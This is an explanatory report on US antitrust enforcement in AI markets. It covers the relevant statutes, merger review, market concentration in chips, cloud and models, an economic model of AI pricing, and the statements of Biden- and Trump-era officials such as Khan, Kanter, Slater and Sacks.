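# US Antitrust Enforcement in AI Markets: What Officials and Advisers Have Said and What Has Been Done

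## US antitrust law and the people who enforce it

US antitrust law protects competition between businesses by forbidding agreements that restrain competition, unlawful monopolies, and mergers that lessen competition. Congress passed the first federal antitrust statute in 1890, and courts have since applied its few sentences to oil, telephones, operating systems and search engines. Since 2023, officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations have said that a handful of technology firms hold too much power and that antitrust law should keep the markets for artificial intelligence open. They usually mean Alphabet (the parent of Google), Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, together known as Big Tech; the chip designer Nvidia is a separate concern.

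AI reaches its users through several layers of supply, which people in the field call the AI stack. The bottom layer is chips, where Nvidia leads. The second is cloud computing, the data-center capacity that Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out. The third is models, followed by distribution (the phones, browsers and search engines through which people reach a model) and then applications. Google works in every layer. It designs chips, rents out computing, trains the Gemini models, and owns both the Android operating system and the Chrome browser. The layers matter in law because the government challenges mergers that join a supplier to its customer, such as a chip company and a model developer, less often than mergers that remove a competitor, such as one between two model developers.

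### The statutes

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so a violation requires at least two independent parties. Two frontier labs (companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind) would violate section 1 if they agreed on what to charge for access to their models, but a lab that doubled its price on its own would not.

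Section 2 of the same act applies to a company acting alone. The Congressional Research Service's *Antitrust Law* (2025) lists two elements of unlawful monopolization. First, the company must have monopoly power, which courts typically infer from a market share of at least 60% and substantial barriers to entry. Second, it must have excluded rivals by some means other than a better product or business skill. Being large is not illegal in itself, and the FTC notes that charging high prices isn't either. The Justice Department's search case against Google shows how section 2 can affect AI. In 2024 the court found that Google had unlawfully kept its search monopoly, partly through contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. In 2025 the court barred Google from making exclusive contracts of this kind, including for its Gemini app.

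Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 bars any merger or acquisition whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition" or to move a market toward monopoly. The word "may" lets the government challenge a deal based on a prediction that it will harm competition. In December 2021 the FTC sued to stop Nvidia from buying Arm, a British company whose chip designs Nvidia's rivals license, arguing that Nvidia could use Arm to hold those rivals back. The companies dropped the deal two months later.

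For mergers between competitors, the government has a shortcut called the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's market share. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a market with shares of 30%, 30%, 30% and 10%, which scores 2,800. If one of the larger firms bought the smallest, the score would rise by 600, to 3,400. Under the agencies' 2023 guidelines, a merger is presumed illegal if it leaves the score above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100, though the companies may rebut the presumption. The government has no comparable shortcut for a merger between a supplier and a customer, so it has to show how the merged firm could harm rivals, for instance by raising the price of something they need or refusing to sell it to them. Many of the largest AI deals join a cloud or chip company to a model developer, so the government would often have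 to make this harder case.

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, also from 1914, bans "unfair methods of competition". It covers everything the Sherman Act forbids and somewhat more. If the head of one AI lab privately proposed to another that both raise prices, and the other refused, they would not have made an agreement and so would not have violated section 1 of the Sherman Act. The FTC could still treat the proposal as an unfair method of competition.

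None of these provisions makes power itself unlawful. According to the Congressional Research Service, modern antitrust cases generally depend on whether conduct lets a firm use market power in ways that reduce innovation or the welfare of consumers or society as a whole. Aims such as protecting small businesses or dispersing concentrated power carried more weight in the 1950s and 1960s but now have little influence on outcomes. Reformers known as Neo-Brandeisians, after the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis, want to restore those aims. A speech about Big Tech's political power may therefore describe a real problem that the government could not win an antitrust case over.

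### How courts judge agreements between competitors

Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement outright under the per se rule, which covers price fixing, bid rigging and the division of markets among competitors. The plaintiff has to prove only that the agreement existed. The defendants may not argue that their prices were reasonable or that the agreement did some good.

Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which means examining how an agreement affects competition in a particular market. The Supreme Court set out the steps in a 2018 case about American Express. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The defendant may then justify the agreement by pointing to a benefit to competition, such as a better product. If it does, the plaintiff must show that a less restrictive arrangement could have achieved the same benefit. These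 cases are slow and expensive, and plaintiffs lose most of them, so much depends on which rule the court chooses at the start.

In an earlier edition of its brief, the Congressional Research Service (2024) also described an intermediate category of "quick look" cases, in which a court treats an agreement as inherently suspect and condemns it without a detailed study of the market. Courts have used this approach for limits on output in markets where competitors must cooperate to some degree, and for agreements whose motives are arguably noncommercial. An agreement among AI labs to withhold stronger models for safety reasons would share features of both. However, the framework is not settled, so it is a poor basis for predicting how a court would rule.

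### How the government reviews a merger

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to report large deals to both the Justice Department and the FTC and then wait before closing. *Unit 2. The DOJ/FTC Merger Review Process* (Collins, 2026), a set of Georgetown University teaching notes, gives the current thresholds. Deals worth $133.9 million or less need no filing, while those worth more than $535.5 million need one unless an exemption applies. For deals between those figures, the filing requirement depends on the size of the companies.

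Because of the act's exemptions and definitions, a large company can put billions of dollars into an AI developer, or license a startup's technology and hire its engineers, without necessarily having to file. The act covers only purchases of voting securities or assets. An exclusive license counts as an asset, but a nonexclusive one does not. Purely passive holdings of up to 10% are exempt, as are securities that may later convert into voting shares but carry no present vote. A stake in a partnership or limited liability company is reportable only if it brings control, meaning a right to at least half of the profits or half of the assets on dissolution. The agencies may still use the Clayton Act to challenge deals that nobody had to report, and even deals they have already reviewed and let through. But they have to find out about the unreported deals, and they have to decide that a challenge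 is worth the effort.

After the companies file, the two agencies decide which of them will review the deal, sometimes after a dispute that uses up most of the first waiting period, which is normally 30 days. Staff call customers and read the companies' internal documents about competition. Collins considers those documents and the deal documents the only parts of the filing that really matter. Staff give customers' views great weight and rivals' views little, because a merger that raises prices usually benefits rivals. An AI startup's complaint about a merger is therefore more persuasive if the startup buys from one of the merging firms than if it only competes with them.

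In February 2025 the agencies began requiring a much fuller filing, including descriptions of where the two companies compete and what they supply to each other's rivals. A federal court in Texas threw out the new form in February 2026, holding that the FTC had not shown that its benefits outweighed its costs. Companies went back to the old form. By early August the agencies had asked for public comment on a replacement but had not proposed one.

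If the agency still has concerns after the first 30 days, it issues a "second request", a demand for documents, data and sworn answers. Collins lists the common triggers: incriminating documents, strong customer complaints, a merger that leaves four or fewer competitors, or an obvious chance to shut rivals out of something they need. Compliance typically takes 8 to 30 weeks, and the companies must then wait another 30 days. They often agree to wait longer, because the agency will sue if it runs out of time. The agencies issued 41 second requests in fiscal 2025, down from 59 the year before. The FTC's *Merger Review* says the vast majority of deals go ahead after the initial review.

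After reviewing a deal, the agency may close its investigation, accept a settlement, or go to court. The companies may also abandon the deal. Neither agency can block a deal without a court order. The FTC says it asks a federal court to block a deal temporarily while an administrative trial decides the merits, but Collins reports that it now also asks the federal court for permanent relief, as the Justice Department always has.

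These investigations have ended in settlement much more often since the start of 2025. Collins reproduces the law firm Dechert's count of "significant" investigations, which leaves out those that an agency dropped without a public statement. In 2023 and 2024, 4 of 29 ended in a settlement, 14 in the companies abandoning the deal and 11 in litigation. From the start of 2025 to the middle of 2026, 15 of 25 ended in a settlement, 2 in abandonment and 5 in litigation. The change is large enough that it probably reflects policy, although the numbers are small and the mix of deals differs from year to year. Collins says the agencies under Biden largely stopped considering settlements.

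### How a monopoly case runs

No filing triggers a monopolization case, and no statute sets its timetable. It may begin with a complaint from a rival, a question from Congress or a newspaper story. Investigators compel documents and testimony, often for a year or more, and then either drop the matter or file a complaint. If the government seeks only a court order, not damages, a judge decides the case without a jury.

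In the first phase, the court decides whether the defendant is liable. The government must define a market, prove that the defendant has monopoly power in it, and show that the defendant's conduct harmed competition. The defendant then offers its justifications, and the government tries to rebut them or to show that the harm outweighs them. Courts decide many cases on market definition, before they consider the conduct. For example, a firm with 90% of the market for "general search engines" may have a far smaller share of the market for "ways to look something up", particularly now that people ask chatbots questions.

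If the government wins, the court decides the remedy in a second phase, with its own evidence and often its own trial. Either side may then appeal to a federal court of appeals and ask the Supreme Court to take the case. This process takes years. The Justice Department sued Google over search in October 2020, before ChatGPT existed. The court ruled on liability in August 2024 and on the remedy in September 2025, with appeals still to come.

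### Remedies and settlements

Antitrust remedies can be structural, changing what a company owns, or behavioral, restricting what it does. In the search case, the Justice Department asked the court to make Google sell Chrome, a structural remedy that Roll Call's *Sacks seen bringing ‘on the ground’ experience to AI’s global challenges* mentioned in December 2024. The judge refused and chose behavioral measures, such as the limits on exclusive contracts. The case for structural remedies is that they remove the incentive to exclude rivals and need little supervision afterwards, but a break-up is hard to reverse and may destroy useful links between products, and judges have been wary of ordering one. In 2000 a trial judge ordered Microsoft split into two companies. A year later the court of appeals upheld much of the finding that Microsoft had broken the law but threw out the break-up, and the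 Justice Department settled for limits on Microsoft's conduct.

Most settlements with the Justice Department are consent decrees, in which the company accepts certain obligations without a finding against it and a federal judge makes them binding. The Tunney Act of 1974 governs how judges approve these decrees. The department must publish the proposed decree with a statement of its likely effect on competition, allow 60 days for public comment, and answer the comments. The judge then decides whether the decree is in the public interest. In practice, judges defer heavily to the department. An appeals court held in 1995, in an earlier Microsoft case, that a judge may not reject a decree for failing to address claims the government never brought.

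The act also has gaps. It does not cover FTC settlements, which the commission itself approves as consent orders after taking public comment. It also does not apply when the Justice Department drops a case or closes an investigation, or when companies restructure a merger to the agency's satisfaction before any complaint is filed, a practice lawyers call "fix-it-first". The department therefore has to put even a weak settlement before a judge, but it can decide not to sue without that review.

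### Who can bring a case

Four kinds of plaintiff enforce these laws, and their powers only partly overlap. The Antitrust Division of the Justice Department enforces the Sherman and Clayton Acts in federal court, and it alone can bring federal criminal charges. According to the FTC, the maximum criminal penalties are $100 million for a corporation and $1 million and ten years in prison for an individual, though prosecutors generally bring charges only in clear cases such as price fixing. An assistant attorney general, whom the Senate must confirm, heads the division and ranks below the associate attorney general and the attorney general.

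The FTC is a commission separate from the Justice Department, and its members vote on whether to sue. Both agencies enforce the Clayton Act. Only the FTC can enforce section 5 of the FTC Act, which it can use to challenge conduct that violates the Sherman Act. It can try cases before its own administrative judges. It can also compel companies to answer questions for an industry study, even when it doesn't suspect anyone of a violation. In January 2024 it used that power to examine partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers.

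State attorneys general can sue under both federal antitrust law and their own states' laws without federal permission, and can seek damages for their residents. After the Justice Department settled its objections to the merger of the mobile carriers T-Mobile and Sprint in 2019, a group of states still went to trial to block the deal, but lost.

Private plaintiffs, including competitors and customers, can sue for three times the damages they suffered and for an order to stop the conduct. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued Apple and OpenAI in August 2025 over ChatGPT's place on the iPhone. Private plaintiffs can bring a case that every public enforcer has declined, but they cannot compel documents before they file, and they must show that the conduct harmed them through its effect on competition.

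### Enforcers and advisers

White House advisers, who are in none of these categories, may draft executive orders, speak for the president and press their views on the agencies, but they cannot issue a subpoena or sign a complaint. The table lists the officials whose words and decisions matter most for AI.

| Person | Office | Dates | Authority over cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lina Khan | Chair of the FTC | June 2021 – January 2025 | Yes, with a commission vote |
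| Jonathan Kanter | Assistant attorney general, Antitrust Division | November 2021 – December 2024 | Yes |
| Tim Wu | Special assistant to the president for technology and competition policy | March 2021 – January 2023 | No |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the FTC | From January 2025 | Yes, with a commission vote |
| Gail Slater | Assistant attorney general, Antitrust Division | March 2025 – February 2026 | Yes |
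| Stanley Woodward | Associate attorney general | From late 2025 | Yes, as the division's superior |
| David Sacks | White House AI and crypto czar, then co-chair of the president's science council | January 2025 – March 2026; council from March 2026 | No |
| Michael Kratsios | Director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | From March 2025 | No |
| Sriram Krishnan | Senior White House policy adviser on AI | Named in December 2024 | No |

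After Slater left, Omeed Assefi became acting head of the Antitrust Division. In June, Godoy (2026) reported in *Trump to tap telecom regulatory lawyer as DOJ antitrust head* that Trump was expected to nominate Adam Candeub, the general counsel of the Federal Communications Commission, as permanent head. Late that month, Woodward took over direct oversight of the division, according to Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers*. Several Democrats questioned Candeub's independence at his Senate hearing in August, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Presses DOJ Antitrust Pick On Independence*. Woodward was still associate attorney general in November, when CBS News' *You can't put a company in jail* profiled him as the department's third-ranking official. He reports to Todd Blanche, whom the Senate confirmed as attorney general in August by 50 votes to 49, according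 to Law360's *Senate Confirms Todd Blanche To Be AG*.

Sacks, a venture capitalist and former PayPal executive, served as a "special government employee", a part-time status limited to 130 days a year, and did not need Senate confirmation. When he was appointed in December 2024, Axios' *Trump picks David Sacks as his AI guy* said he would lack the direct power of a more formal office and questioned how much authority he could build while working only part-time in government. Sacks stepped down as czar in March 2026. Mitchell (2026), in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*, reported that he would co-chair the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology with Kratsios. The council's members include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen.

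## How concentrated AI markets are

Concentration varies widely between layers of the AI industry. Nvidia supplies most of the world's AI computing power. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold about three-fifths of the cloud market. A few labs keep overtaking one another with better models, and the price of a given level of model performance is falling very fast. People who call AI markets closed and people who call them fiercely competitive can both cite sound figures, often because they are describing different layers.

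### The concentration index in practice

Because the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index squares market shares, large firms count for more than their share alone would suggest. Take a hypothetical market in which four firms hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The squares are 1,600, 900, 400 and 100, and the index is 3,000. If the two smallest firms merged, their joint share of 30% would contribute 900 instead of 500, and the index would rise by 400, to 3,400. (The increase is always twice the product of the two shares.)

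This merger would far exceed the guidelines' thresholds of 1,800 and 100, so the agencies would presume it illegal. The companies could still argue that two weak firms would compete better against the market leader together. The index measures how firms divide sales today, not how easily a new firm could enter, and the result depends heavily on which products count as part of the market.

### Chips

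Nvidia's share of the AI chip market depends on how it is measured. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), a November overview from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the five largest designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025. Nvidia accounted for roughly half of those chips but over 66% of their computing capacity, because its chips were more powerful on average. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) put its share of computing power at about three-fifths in November 2026, which may reflect a real decline or only a different way of counting.

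In August 2026, the Chinese financial news service 财联社 put Nvidia's share of the market for these chips, also called AI accelerators, at about 90% (*英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻*). Much of the gap probably comes from Google, which ships the second-largest volume but has used most of its chips in its own data centers. Those chips add to the world's computing capacity but barely appear in a count of sales to outside customers. Nvidia is therefore near the 60% line for monopoly power if the market includes chips that companies make for themselves, and far above it if it doesn't.

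The estimates also have wide margins of error. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* relies on earnings reports, analysts and news coverage, and most of its 90% confidence intervals span about a factor of two. Epoch is most confident about Nvidia and least confident about Amazon. Still, no plausible correction would make the market unconcentrated. A 60% share alone contributes 3,600 points to the index. At that share, if Nvidia bought a competing designer with only 1% of the market, the deal would add 120 points and trigger the presumption.

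Nvidia's profits are high too. 财联社 reports that one of its high-end accelerators sells for about $30,000 and that its profit margin is 75%, some 20 percentage points above its closest competitor's. At that margin, a $30,000 chip would cost $7,500 to supply, and at the competitor's margin the same chip would sell for about $16,700. A better product or a shortage can produce such margins without unlawful conduct, and most of the major AI companies say they want more chips than they can buy.

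High margins also attract competitors. About 150 companies are working on more than 200 AI chip designs, and AMD's data-center revenue more than doubled in a year, to $6.7 billion a quarter. Google has begun selling its chips to other companies, including Anthropic, and OpenAI is developing a chip with the manufacturer Broadcom. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second. The combined computing capacity of the chips shipped each quarter doubled over the same period, to the equivalent of 2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips.

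Many of the startups are targeting inference, the running of finished models, which can be done on a wider range of processors than training can. They may win less of that market than they hoped. *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* (Chen, 2026) described Nvidia's dominance as extending from training into inference.

Most challengers also depend on the same suppliers as Nvidia. TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all leading AI chips. Three companies make most of the specialized memory, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Nvidia's long relationship with TSMC secures it capacity in the most advanced factories, so a startup with a better chip design may still struggle to get it manufactured. Huawei, with about 6% of AI chips in 2025, uses a separate supply chain because US export controls restrict its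 access to TSMC.

### Cloud computing

No company has close to half of the cloud market. According to Synergy Research Group figures in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026), businesses worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier.

| Company | Share of world market | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 26% | 676 |
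| Microsoft | 19% | 361 |
| Google | 16% | 256 |
| Oracle | 4% | 16 |
| Alibaba | 4% | 16 |
| SpaceX/xAI | 3% | 9 |
| Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce | 2% each | 12 |
| Twelve others, including OpenAI | about 1% each | 12 |

These contributions add up to 1,358, and the firms too small to list would add very little. On these figures, Microsoft could buy Oracle's cloud business without triggering the presumption, since the index would rise by 152 to only about 1,510. A merger of Microsoft's and Google's cloud businesses would add 608 points and bring the index to about 1,970, above the threshold.

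Over the previous year, Google's market share rose three percentage points, Amazon's fell three and Microsoft's fell one. Their combined share fell only slightly, from 62% to 61%, even though some newcomers grew very quickly. Anthropic and SpaceX, which had acquired Elon Musk's AI company xAI, entered Synergy's top ten for the first time. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, expects many newcomers to have trouble making a profit and some to merge.

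These shares cover ordinary storage and databases as well as AI, and they are worldwide, so they include Chinese providers that few American companies would consider. A court might define a narrower market, such as large clusters of AI chips for rent in the United States, where the shares could be quite different. Entering that market would also be expensive. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate.

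### Models and assistants

Revenue shares are a poor guide to frontier models, whose ranking can change in weeks, so researchers often compare capabilities instead. Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single capabilities index. Globaia, a website that charts the results, counts 12 times since March 2023 that one lab took the record from another. In Epoch AI's table of record-setting models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed OpenAI's o1 at the end of March 2025, scoring 144.6 to o1's 142.7. OpenAI's o3 took the record back 16 days later with 147.1, but the uncertainty ranges of Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 overlap, so the lead may not have changed hands. By November 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top.

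A lead that lasts two weeks gives a lab little power over prices. But only a few labs are competing for the lead, and even a market split equally among three firms would have a concentration index of 3,333. The cost of joining them has also risen steeply. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI found that computing made up 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies that publish a breakdown.

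Consumer assistants are harder to compare. Some companies count weekly users and others monthly ones, and a person who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini is counted by both companies. Other contenders include Anthropic's Claude, Meta AI, Microsoft's Copilot and xAI's Grok. The market's boundary is also unclear, since the judge in the Google search case treated chatbots as a growing rival to search. A startup can offer an assistant without training a model, by paying to use another company's. Reaching customers is harder, because Big Tech owns the phone operating systems, browsers, office software and social networks where people would find it.

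### How incumbents could stay ahead

Market shares show who leads now but not whether the leaders can keep rivals out. Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*, quotes Gail Slater, the former head of the Antitrust Division, as saying that the AI stack "could theoretically trigger nearly every classic antitrust issue". Much of the argument is still theoretical, and the evidence for the several mechanisms it rests on is uneven.

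The simplest barrier to entry is the cost of computing. A lab pays to train a model before earning anything from it, and a company with a billion customers can spread that cost over more people than one with a million. Investors can cover the cost for smaller companies, as Anthropic's growth shows, although some of the largest investors are themselves cloud companies. So far, the barrier has favored companies with access to capital, not only those that were already large.

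Data could be a more durable advantage. In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (2025), the economists Susan Athey of Stanford and Fiona Scott Morton of Yale warn that established companies in both consumer and business software may control data that AI products need. An assistant that can read a company's email, calendar and files is much more useful than one that can't, and the supplier of the email system can decide whether a rival's assistant has access to it.

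Many people use whatever comes with their phone, so a company that owns the phone's software or pays to be the default gains users even if its product isn't better. The default contracts in the Google search case are an example.

Bundling has a similar effect on price. If an office-software subscription includes an assistant at no extra charge, a rival has to persuade customers to pay for a second one. Slater's example is a dominant cloud provider that favors its own AI products through bundling, better prices or preferential access to computing. These cases are hard to judge because customers may gain from a bundle at first and be harmed only later, if rivals leave and the price goes up.

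Switching suppliers is harder at some layers than at others. Developers have spent years writing programs for CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary software, and moving to another company's chips can mean rewriting and retesting those programs. Developers can often move an application from one lab's model to another's with modest changes, though this may become harder as assistants accumulate a record of each customer's work and preferences.

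A company that owns several layers can withhold something its rivals need, and would do so if the extra profit from weakening them in one market exceeded the sales it gave up in another. Bologa mentions a reported FTC investigation of Arm, which now competes in data-center chips with some of the companies that license its designs. She also describes a Justice Department inquiry into Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models. That deal would not raise the concentration index for chips, because Hugging Face doesn't sell any.

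Companies that own more than one layer can also create competition. Google developed its own chips largely because it had its own data centers to fill, and those chips are now among the main alternatives to Nvidia's. A rule that barred cloud companies from designing chips would have protected Nvidia from this competition.

### What market power could do to wages and prices

If one company controlled a layer of the AI stack, even people who never buy AI could be affected. Athey and Scott Morton model a small country that imports its AI from a single foreign supplier, which charges each firm an access fee to adopt AI and a usage fee for each unit it uses. The country has two sectors, neither of which trades abroad. In one, many firms make competing products and can use AI, and new firms can enter by paying a domestic license fee. The other sector, such as teaching or care work, employs skilled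 and unskilled workers and doesn't use AI.

A firm either adopts AI fully or not at all. If it does, it needs no unskilled workers, though it still needs some skilled ones. The displaced workers move to the other sector, where each additional worker adds less output than the one before, and their wages fall.

The supplier can raise its fees until firms would do better to return to human labor. Firms can now hire the displaced workers for less than before AI arrived, which makes returning to human labor more attractive and limits what the supplier can charge. The paper calls the highest combinations of fees that firms will accept the "adoption frontier", and the supplier typically sets its prices there. At those prices, firms gain almost nothing by adopting AI. The displaced workers have still lost their jobs, and the savings go abroad as fees.

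The effect on the country's welfare is the product of three ratios:

W₁/W₀ = (m₀/m₁)^α × (F/(F+φ))^(α/(σ−1)) × (Y₁/Y₀)

W is real income, and the subscripts 0 and 1 stand for the economy without and with AI. The first ratio is the gain from cheaper production, where m is the cost of making one more unit in the sector that uses AI and α is the share of household spending that goes to that sector. The second ratio is the loss of variety when fewer firms enter. F is the license fee, φ is the access fee, and σ measures how readily consumers switch between products. The third ratio is the change in national income, Y, measured against prices in the other sector.

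Suppose households spend half their income on the AI-using sector, σ is 3, AI halves the unit cost, and the access fee equals the license fee. The first ratio is then 1.41 and the second is 0.84, so their product is 1.19. The country is worse off if national income falls by more than about 16%. Without the access fee, that threshold would be about 29%.

Athey and Scott Morton describe a possible "double harm" to unskilled workers, whose real wages fall when cheap AI arrives and fall again when its price rises. A small price increase makes the products they buy more expensive but doesn't bring their jobs back, because firms have already switched completely to AI. In standard models, by contrast, a higher price for AI helps the workers it displaced because it gives firms a reason to hire them back.

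This result holds only if households spend enough on the AI-using sector for its prices to matter and the other sector can, to some degree, substitute skilled and unskilled workers for each other. Bologa writes without qualification that market power in AI leads to double harm, but Athey and Scott Morton claim only to identify conditions under which it does.

In the model, if a government caps the usage fee, the supplier can raise the access fee, and if it caps the access fee, the supplier can raise the usage fee, so capping only one may achieve little. The government has to restrain both fees or bring in competition. It also has to help displaced workers become productive elsewhere, for instance through training or by hiring more teachers and nurses. Athey and Scott Morton add that limiting profits too aggressively could discourage investment in better AI.

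The model fits the United States imperfectly. It assumes that AI companies are foreign-owned, but many of the leading ones are American, so more of the fees would stay in the country. Athey and Scott Morton still consider the assumption a useful approximation where profits don't circulate widely. The model also assumes a monopoly and does not test whether one exists. Nvidia comes closest to being a monopoly, while the labs are much further from it because they keep overtaking one another.

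### Falling prices and open models

The best evidence of competition is the falling price of using models. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026) summarizes Epoch AI's estimates of the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks over time. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold in game-based puzzles.

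The price of a given level of AI performance falls fastest when that level is new, by about 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium, until competition and better technology remove it. If they are right, labs have market power, but only for a short time.

The fall in prices could also have explanations other than competition. A monopolist also lowers its price when its costs fall. If it always charged 50% above cost, and its cost fell from $10 to $1, its price would fall from $15 to $1.50, the same tenfold drop as in a competitive market. In a comment on the article, Nils Lehr asked how much of the decline was due to investors covering the AI companies' losses. Prices that depend on those subsidies could rise again once investors want a return.

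The size of the price decline also depends on the benchmark and the method. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from 3.2-fold a year for a mathematics competition to 1,000-fold for some levels of performance. It also finds that the cost of running frontier models has risen 3- to 18-fold a year. Customers content with last year's performance therefore pay far less than before, but those who always need the best model may pay more.

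Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what labs can charge for older capabilities. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. A lab that stopped improving would soon be competing with models that are nearly free. Epoch expects labs to respond by building better models or by integrating them better with other products, and the second response would favor companies that already own those products. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok says he thinks the threat from open models is smaller than it looks, because the frontier labs' own models are also becoming much cheaper to run at any given level of performance.

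All of this evidence concerns models, and little of it applies to chips. Epoch AI estimates that the computing performance a dollar buys has doubled about every two and a half years, or risen roughly 1.3-fold a year. Most of the 13-fold annual decline must therefore come from other sources, such as more efficient models and thinner margins at the labs. Nvidia's flagship chip cost about six times as much in 2022 as in 2016 but did 17 times as much computation per dollar, so buyers got more for their money each generation while Nvidia remained dominant. The labs can compete away most of their profit on a model while still paying Nvidia's 75% margin on the chips that run it.

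## What Biden's and Trump's advisers have said about antitrust

Officials of both administrations have called Big Tech too powerful, but for different reasons, some of which could not support an antitrust case. In December 2024, when Donald Trump announced that he would nominate Gail Slater to head the Antitrust Division, he wrote on Truth Social that Big Tech had "run wild for years". He combined a complaint about markets with one about speech, accusing the companies of stifling competition and of using their market power against the rights of Americans and of Little Tech. Advisers and investors use the term "Little Tech" for startups that compete with Big Tech.

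### Censorship, startups and prices

People often conflate three complaints about Big Tech: that it censors people, crushes startups, and raises prices or reduces choice.

Censorship here means a platform removing posts, or a payment company closing accounts, because of someone's politics. No antitrust statute forbids a private company from doing this on its own. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court's majority wrote that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about which posts to show in a curated feed. A plaintiff could still bring an antitrust claim by showing that competitors agreed to shut someone out, which would fall under section 1 of the Sherman Act. Or it could argue that heavy-handed moderation is a kind of poor quality that a monopolist imposes because its users have nowhere else to go. Either way, it would have to prove the agreement or the unlawful monopoly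 as in any other antitrust case. A break-up might not help, since the smaller companies could keep the same rules on speech.

Harm to startups is an ordinary antitrust claim when a dominant company excludes them by some means other than a better product, such as by cutting off access to something they need. A startup's failure isn't enough, because the law protects competition, not competitors, as the Supreme Court said in 1962. A startup that loses customers to a better search engine has no case. Startups and their investors want protection from Big Tech while the startups are growing, but many investors hope to sell to Big Tech eventually, and strict merger enforcement makes that harder.

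Courts are most familiar with claims about prices and choice. But many digital products are free to users, so enforcers also look at privacy, quality and the range of products on offer. In AI, the complaint might be that a cloud company charges a rival lab too much for computing, or that a phone's owner can't replace its built-in assistant.

### Khan's case for early enforcement

In May 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, Lina Khan, who had chaired the FTC for almost two years, made the best-known argument for acting early. In *We Must Regulate A.I. Here's How*, a New York Times essay, Khan (2023) compared the moment to the mid-2000s, when companies such as Google and Facebook offered popular services for free, made money by tracking users, and bought or locked out companies that threatened them. Khan blamed policy choices for this outcome and wanted officials to choose differently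 this time.

Her economic argument was that a few companies controlled the cloud services, computing power and data that startups needed to build AI. These companies could decide who succeeded by denying rivals those inputs or supplying them on worse terms. She also warned that pricing software could help competitors collude, and that AI would make fraud cheaper to commit. Her argument about inputs combines the startup complaint with the one about choice, and does not involve censorship.

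Khan committed the FTC to enforcing existing laws on collusion, monopolization, mergers, price discrimination and unfair methods of competition. She did not propose a new statute or accuse any company of breaking the law in AI. Gilman (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Organic Folly*, published the same day, complained that he could find neither the regulatory issue nor the "here's how" in Khan's essay, despite its title. He agreed that enforcers should be vigilant within their existing authority, but thought most of the essay a "parade of horribles". That description is fair, since the essay is about what might happen, but Khan's point was that by the time enforcers had proof, the harm would be hard to undo.

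She relied on two precedents, IBM and AT&T. *Lina Khan says that decades-old lessons from IBM could guide the way* (Bove, 2023) describes the IBM case. IBM had about 70% of the computer market when the government sued in 1969, hoping to split it into several companies. The case lasted 13 years and involved nearly 1,000 witnesses. Under that pressure, IBM began to sell its software separately from its hardware, which helped an independent software industry to grow. The government dropped the case in 1982, so the lesson is that the threat of an antitrust judgment can change a company's behavior even if the government never wins one.

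Khan wrote that government action had forced AT&T to open its "patent vault". She appears to have meant a 1956 consent decree that required AT&T to license its existing patents, including those on the transistor. The economist Martin Watzinger and three colleagues later found that the decree increased innovation by other companies, especially young and small ones, but not in telecommunications equipment, where AT&T could still shut rivals out. Bove discusses a different case, which the government filed in 1974 and settled in 1982 by separating AT&T from its local telephone companies. He cites research that found that telecommunications patenting rose 19% between 1981 and 1990, after a decade in which it had been flat or falling.

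These precedents are good evidence that opening up a monopolist can help innovation, but weaker evidence for acting early. IBM had led its market for more than a decade when the government sued, and AT&T had led its own for much longer, whereas Khan was asking for enforcement in a market where nobody yet knew who would dominate.

### Kanter, Wu and the joint statement

Jonathan Kanter, who headed the Antitrust Division, shared Khan's concern from the start. Robertson reported for The Verge in March 2023 that both had promised, at their agencies' joint Enforcers Summit, to look for anticompetitive behavior in AI. In June 2024 Kanter told the Financial Times that he was examining possible "monopoly choke points" throughout the AI stack, including chips, computing power, data, cloud services and engineering talent. He wanted to act quickly because he thought intervening while a market is still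 forming can be less invasive than intervening later.

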